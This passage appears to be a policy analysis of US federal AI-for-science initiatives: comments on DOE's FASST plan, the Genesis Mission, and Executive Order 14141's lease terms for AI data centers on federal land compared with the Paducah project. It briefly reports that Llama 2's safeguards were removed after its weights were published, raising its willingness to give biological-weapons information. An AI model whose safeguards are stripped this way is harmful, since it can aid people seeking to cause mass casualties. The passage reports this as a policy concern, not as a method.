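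Several respondents liked the idea of publicly owned AI. Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) argues that companies may neglect useful research that is unlikely to be profitable, and that relying on a few of them could raise prices and reduce choice. The group wanted DOE to publish model weights in phases, after red-teaming. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, also wanted open source to be a priority, and suggested that open-source developers help with the red-teaming.

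SIIA (2024), a software trade group, supported both FASST and the bill but doubted that DOE could manage alone. It complained that the laboratories kept data in separate, incompatible systems and that DOE made too little use of commercial cloud computing. This advice suited SIIA's members, but the group also cited an estimate by Rick Stevens of DOE's Argonne National Laboratory. He estimated that FASST would need about 2,000 more staff, four times the bill's minimum, and would have to serve some 200,000 researchers a day.

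The most detailed advice on safety came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024), in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, wanted DOE to share most biological data but restrict a small part, such as data on what makes a virus spread more easily or evade immunity. They advised DOE not to let anyone use its resources to build models likely to create a pandemic risk unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risk. DOE should never publish the weights of such models. Before testing other models, it should decide what results would count as too dangerous and how it would respond. Where a laboratory experiment was necessary, DOE should use a harmless microbe as a stand-in.

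The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) similarly proposes that DOE use test results to decide how much of a model to release. The group also wanted tests for failures that involve no malicious user, which an agency accustomed to thinking about weapons might overlook.

These respondents partly agreed about openness, since Public Knowledge accepted limits on access to some models and Johns Hopkins wanted most data to be open. The hard cases are models that look safe when tested but become dangerous after further training. Hanke and colleagues pointed to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Someone removed its safeguards, and the altered version was much more likely to give information about biological weapons. Releasing a model in phases does not solve this problem, because DOE could not take back the weights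 after the final phase.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, through Executive Order 14363. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Scientific productivity has no agreed measure, so it will be hard to tell whether the program has succeeded.

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs DOE to build an American Science and Security Platform that combines supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The platform covers most of what FASST had planned under data, computing and applications. A new American Science Cloud is to host the data and models. DOE had until August 21, 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. *Genesis Mission*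 (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the combined capacity of DOE's supercomputers at more than 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI models typically use.

Companies play a large part in Genesis. DOE set up a consortium for them in February 2026 and required large teams applying for project funding to include a private partner. Companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 awards, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. In October, 11 companies pledged AI tools and computing credits, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. Anthropic also contributed, although DOE had been reviewing its contracts with the company earlier that year.

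By then DOE had selected 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a computer simulation of its fusion device to improve how the device runs. More than 15 other agencies have also joined, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, covers DOE's spending on the platform itself.

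The published figures for Genesis measure different things:

| Amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | DOE awards to develop the platform | IFP |
| $293 million | DOE's 2026 call for project teams | Wilkinson |
| $159 million | 12 larger DOE projects, October 2026 | Department of Energy |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by federal agencies, July 2026 | White House |
| $2.4 billion | Companies' AI tools and computing credits, October 2026 | Wilkinson |

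Some of these amounts may overlap. The three DOE amounts add up to about $770 million at most, a third of what the Senate bill would originally have authorized for a single year of FASST. The companies' $2.4 billion matches that yearly figure, but it consists of products and services, which DOE cannot use to pay scientists.

Like Order 14110, the Genesis order provided no money. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the program, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

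### Did FASST survive under another name?

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes on his website that Genesis has "replaced" FASST. This is his own judgment, but a reasonable one, because the Department of Energy is using the same 17 laboratories for a very similar purpose. FASST was to build the "world's most powerful" scientific AI systems, and DOE now promises the "world's most powerful scientific platform". But the Genesis order does not mention FASST, and the resemblance does not prove that its drafters worked from the earlier plan. Any administration that wanted to use AI for science would probably have turned to DOE's data and computers.

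The safety pillar is the clearest difference. The White House order has many rules to protect the platform from spies and thieves, including cybersecurity standards, protection of classified data and vetting of users. But it does not tell DOE to study how its models behave, test them for dangerous abilities or hold back a model that fails a test. DOE must report to the president every year on the platform, its discoveries and its partnerships, but the required topics do not include risks from the models. Yet the order calls for AI agents that automate research and for laboratories that AI can direct, and Johns Hopkins had advised DOE to test models together with this kind of laboratory.

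DOE still lists some safety work outside Genesis. FASST's old web address now leads to DOE's page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses the administration's new term for AI and does not mention FASST. Under "Responsible SI", the page lists testbeds, privacy technology, and adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid. The list closely follows the one in DOE's September 2024 slides and repeats the phrase "understanding model thresholds and performance". But the slides used the list to describe DOE's work under Order 14110, not FASST. The safety work that DOE still advertises therefore seems to come from the order that Trump revoked, and the page gives no results from that work.

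## What did the January 2025 order require of AI data centers on federal land, and what survived?

Executive Order 14141 offered companies federal land and faster permits for AI data centers. In return, they would have to pay the full cost, supply new clean power, protect their model weights and let the government evaluate their models. Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before DOE had opened bidding on any site. DOE still offers the land and still makes tenants pay, but it is no longer instructed to require clean power or model evaluations.

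### The bargain

Biden signed the order on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It covers "frontier AI data centers". *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines these as data centers able to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. Biden's staff had "gigawatt-scale" sites in mind, according to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

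A winning company would lease a site from the Defense Department or DOE and own whatever it built there. Agencies would assign staff to its permits. The Defense Department would study the environmental effects of AI data centers in general, so that the review of each site could build on that study. DOE would look for underused connections to the grid.

The company would cover every cost, including fair market rent, the government's environmental reviews, new power lines and decommissioning the site. It would also have to buy an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or work toward using them, and plan to offer spare computing time to startups.

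The order set a fast schedule:

- **February 28, 2025:** the Defense Department and DOE each identify at least three sites, "if possible".
- **March 31, 2025:** they open competitions to lease the sites, which close within 30 days.
- **June 30, 2025:** they announce the winners and finish the rules for leases.
- **End of 2025:** agencies aim to have issued every permit needed for construction.
- **January 1, 2026:** target for starting construction.
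- **December 31, 2027:** target for running at full capacity.

As in NSM-25, the deadlines fell after Biden left office, the first of them 39 days into Trump's term.

### The safety terms

Section 4(h) lists ten lease terms, four of which deal with site security or the dangers of the models.

Tenants had to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security to protect everything developed, used or stored at the site, including model weights. NIST and AISI, the government's AI testing body, were to choose these from available standards, after consulting the Defense Department, DOE and the director of national intelligence. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. DOE was to impose much the same rules on its own land as far as the law allowed.

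Anyone who owned or operated a frontier data center on a federal site had to sign an agreement with AISI on evaluating models for national-security and other significant risks. The agreement covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored" there, so a model trained in a private data center would have been covered if the company ran it on a federal site.

This was a real change, because until then companies had chosen whether to let AISI or NNSA test their models. But the Federal Register text requires only an agreement to "facilitate" research and evaluations. It sets no deadline for a test and no standard for passing one, and gives AISI no power to delay a release. The order also allowed one company to own a data center and another to operate it, and neither had to be the company training models there. A property firm might therefore have signed an agreement about its customers'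 models without having the right to hand them over. The lease, or the firm's contracts with its customers, would have had to resolve this problem.

Tenants also had to collaborate on "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. The same term required them to commit, as appropriate, to giving the government access to those models for national-security work at market rates or better. Biden's White House confirmed in its summary that the assessments would cover the models' usefulness as well as their dangers.

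Finally, tenants had to report who was financing the site and the AI models operating there, and to limit the involvement of anyone the Secretary of Defense or Energy wanted kept out on national security grounds. An investor with a large enough stake may be able to ask for technical information or a say in who gets access, which physical security does not prevent.

These obligations applied only to tenants on federal sites. AISI had one wider task, to evaluate the security implications of publicly available models it considered globally significant, but this required nothing of their developers.

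Even for tenants, the terms were conditional. The two secretaries had to impose them only "to the extent consistent with" their legal powers and with the needs of defense, security or the public. A secretary who thought model evaluations would delay an urgent project could have cited national security as a reason to drop them. Trump's appointees could probably have weakened the terms considerably without revoking the order.

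### Clean power, hour by hour

The most demanding term required companies to have procured, by the time a data center was operating, enough new clean electricity generation to meet its planned needs. The power had to be deliverable to the data center and match its use "on an hourly basis".

Many companies that call their electricity clean match it by the year. They add up what they use in 12 months and buy the same amount of clean power, whenever it happens to be produced. The difference is easiest to see with solar power. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Solar panels with a capacity of 4 GW, producing on average 25% of that capacity, also generate 24 GWh a day:

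4 GW × 25% × 24 hours = 24 GWh

The totals are equal, so the company passes an annual test. But the panels may produce three or four times what the data center needs at noon and nothing at night. The data center then runs on other power from the grid, often gas, and the company fails an hourly test for each of those hours.

Batteries can fix this, but they add cost. To get through a 12-hour night, the company would need to store at least 12 GWh, plus some extra to cover losses. In winter, the nights are longer and the panels produce less than their yearly average, so the company would also need more panels or a second source of power.

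A power source that runs day and night avoids most of the problem. The order counted nuclear and geothermal power as clean, along with wind, hydroelectric power and several other sources. It also accepted fossil fuels if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

### Arguments over the order

Biden argued that AI would matter so much to defense and the economy that the country should not depend on data centers abroad. "We will not let America be out-built," he said in a White House statement. Building at home would make it easier to keep powerful models away from adversaries, and leasing public land would let the government attach conditions.

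Trump objected to the order's conditions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the order "saddled" development with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The climate criticism is fair, since the order addresses clean energy throughout, but the claim about DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is harder to support because none of the ten lease terms deals with it. The closest provision is a preference for bidders with high labor standards.

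The clean-power term could well have slowed construction. Nobody was going to finish a new nuclear plant by the end of 2027, so most tenants would have needed a lot of solar or wind power with batteries. Biden defended the term by saying that data centers that brought their own power would not raise other people's bills. The safety terms were less likely to cause delays, because a company can sign an agreement with AISI during construction and would want to protect its model weights anyway.

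People living near a site also had reason to worry about electricity prices, since a 1 GW data center uses roughly as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. The order made tenants pay for the power lines and generation they needed, and told DOE to report on how AI data centers would affect electricity prices. It steered agencies toward places that wanted a data center and away from places where air pollution already posed an above-average cancer risk. Protection against higher water costs was weaker, because agencies only had to consider those costs when choosing tenants. Agencies had to seek local views but did not need local consent. That matters more on federal land, where residents can lose one of the usual ways to stop a project. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, local zoning rules do not bind federal property inside the city, according to the Department of Energy's *Request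 for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025).

A more basic objection is that the government was helping companies race to build ever more capable models. It would have used public land to speed up that work while testing the models in case they could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The order's rationale is that competitors were already racing, and that it was better to build the models where the United States could secure and examine them.

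That reply works only if the leases led to the models being examined. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land, so nobody would bid if the government asked for more than its land and permits were worth. But if it asked for too little, it would speed up the AI race and learn hardly anything about the models. The government never found out what terms companies would accept.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

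When Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, he left Order 14141 in place. The revocation weakened Order 14141 slightly, because its security standards for tenants were supposed to draw on guidelines NIST had written under Order 14110.

The Department of Energy (DOE) named 16 possible sites on April 3, nearly five weeks after Biden's deadline. *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) credits Trump's orders on AI and energy and does not mention Biden's, though it keeps Biden's target of starting operation by the end of 2027. The sites included Argonne and Brookhaven national laboratories and two former uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. At this stage DOE was asking only for information to help it plan a later competition. It missed the deadlines for opening bidding and announcing winners.

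Trump then revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14318, signed on July 23. The new order keeps the central idea of using federal land for the "expeditious and orderly development of data centers", but it has no terms on clean power, model weights or model evaluation. Published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), it covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, a tenth of the scale that Biden's staff had described. It names power equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, but not for solar or wind.

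Biden's order stated as a principle that AI companies must finance their own infrastructure, although it asked agencies whether existing loan programs could help. Trump's order directs the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

The next day the Department of Energy chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River in South Carolina. Bidding opened in Idaho on September 9, more than five months after the date Biden had set for starting the competitions. Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed on September 30, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. NNSA, the agency that had tested Claude, ran the Savannah River competition. Tenants there would pay for everything, including the removal of their buildings at the end, and would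 have to arrange their own grid connection, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

The sites differ greatly in size. The law firm Perkins Coie counted 44,000 acres on offer in Idaho and about 785 at Paducah. Oak Ridge had only about 245, some of them hard to build on. One tract there includes the footprint of K-25, a mile-long plant that enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project and is now part of a national historical park. Existing agreements allow only commemoration on the footprint. Even if the parties amended them, DOE presumed that a new building would have to convey the scale of the old one to visitors on a viewing platform. Radioactive technetium has also contaminated groundwater under part of the tract. Developers could easily prefer undeveloped land elsewhere, even though federal land may come with quick permits.

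### Paducah measured against the 2025 terms

Portsmouth was not among the four sites. DOE still announced a partnership there first and then used it as the model for Paducah, according to its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

DOE announced the Paducah project on July 29, 2026. The investment company Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8 GW data center campus, and the energy company NextEra plans to build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries at or near the site. DOE puts the investment at more than $100 billion and expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. WPLG's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that DOE is relying on private equity to fund the project. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement.

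Biden's terms have not applied since July 2025, so the Paducah project does not have to meet them. Comparing the project with those terms shows what the revocation changed.

| Term in Order 14141 | Paducah plan | Would it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant pays the full cost | Privately funded | Apparently |
| Enough new generation for the data center | 2 GW of gas for a 1.8 GW campus | Yes |
| Clean power, matched by the hour | Gas, with no carbon capture announced | No |
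| Full operation by the end of 2027 | Construction complete in 2031 | No |
| Security standards for model weights | None announced | No sign of it |
| Agreement to evaluate models | None announced | No sign of it |
| Limits on investors | DOE sought bids from US companies | In part |

Unlike the panels in the solar example, Paducah's gas plants can run at night, so they could match the campus's demand hour by hour, but their electricity would not be clean. Storing gas power in the batteries would not make it clean. If gas supplied a steady 1.8 GW all year, at a typical 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the plants would emit about 6 million tonnes a year.

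DOE also promises spare electricity for the region, which should help lower bills. The margin looks thin, because with the campus at full load the gas plants would have 0.2 GW left over, and less whenever one was down for maintenance. The batteries can shift power to the hours of highest demand, but they do not generate any.

Even without Biden's conditions, which Trump complained would hold up construction, the Paducah campus is due to be finished in 2031, four years after Biden's target. Some of that delay comes from restarting the process under a new president, and parts of the very large campus might open sooner. Biden's clean-power requirement might have delayed it further. But it seems that building at this scale takes a long time under any rules, and that the 2027 target was never very realistic.

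### Does any lease now protect weights or require model evaluations?

The Department of Energy mentions neither in its announcement on Paducah and names no AI developer that will use the campus. When it opened the bidding, it planned to judge proposals on technological readiness, finances and permitting plans, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025).

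The Oak Ridge solicitation gives much more detail. Its general lease requirements cover subjects from insurance to soil erosion, but not model evaluation or the protection of model weights. Construction must meet DOE's security requirements, and tenants may not do anything that harms the security of the site. These rules protect DOE's land and its neighbors but would not stop someone from copying a model over a network.

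The bidder's finances and the return to the government counted most in choosing a winner. The Department of Energy wanted new power generation but would let a data center open on ordinary grid electricity and add its own supply later. Biden's order would have required the new supply from the start.

The limits on investors survived best, and in one respect became stricter. Bidders at Oak Ridge had to be American companies under majority domestic ownership and control, disclose foreign connections, and report any change within 15 business days. DOE would keep checking for foreign influence throughout the lease. It could exclude a person or company from the project, or end the lease if it found a serious risk that it could not otherwise reduce, and the tenant could not appeal.

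DOE could still require model evaluations in a lease, because the solicitation's list of requirements is explicitly not exhaustive. DOE would also have to approve any sublease, so it could set conditions when an AI company moves in. But a developer that only buys computing time from the operator might not need a sublease, in which case DOE would have to put the condition in its contract with the operator.
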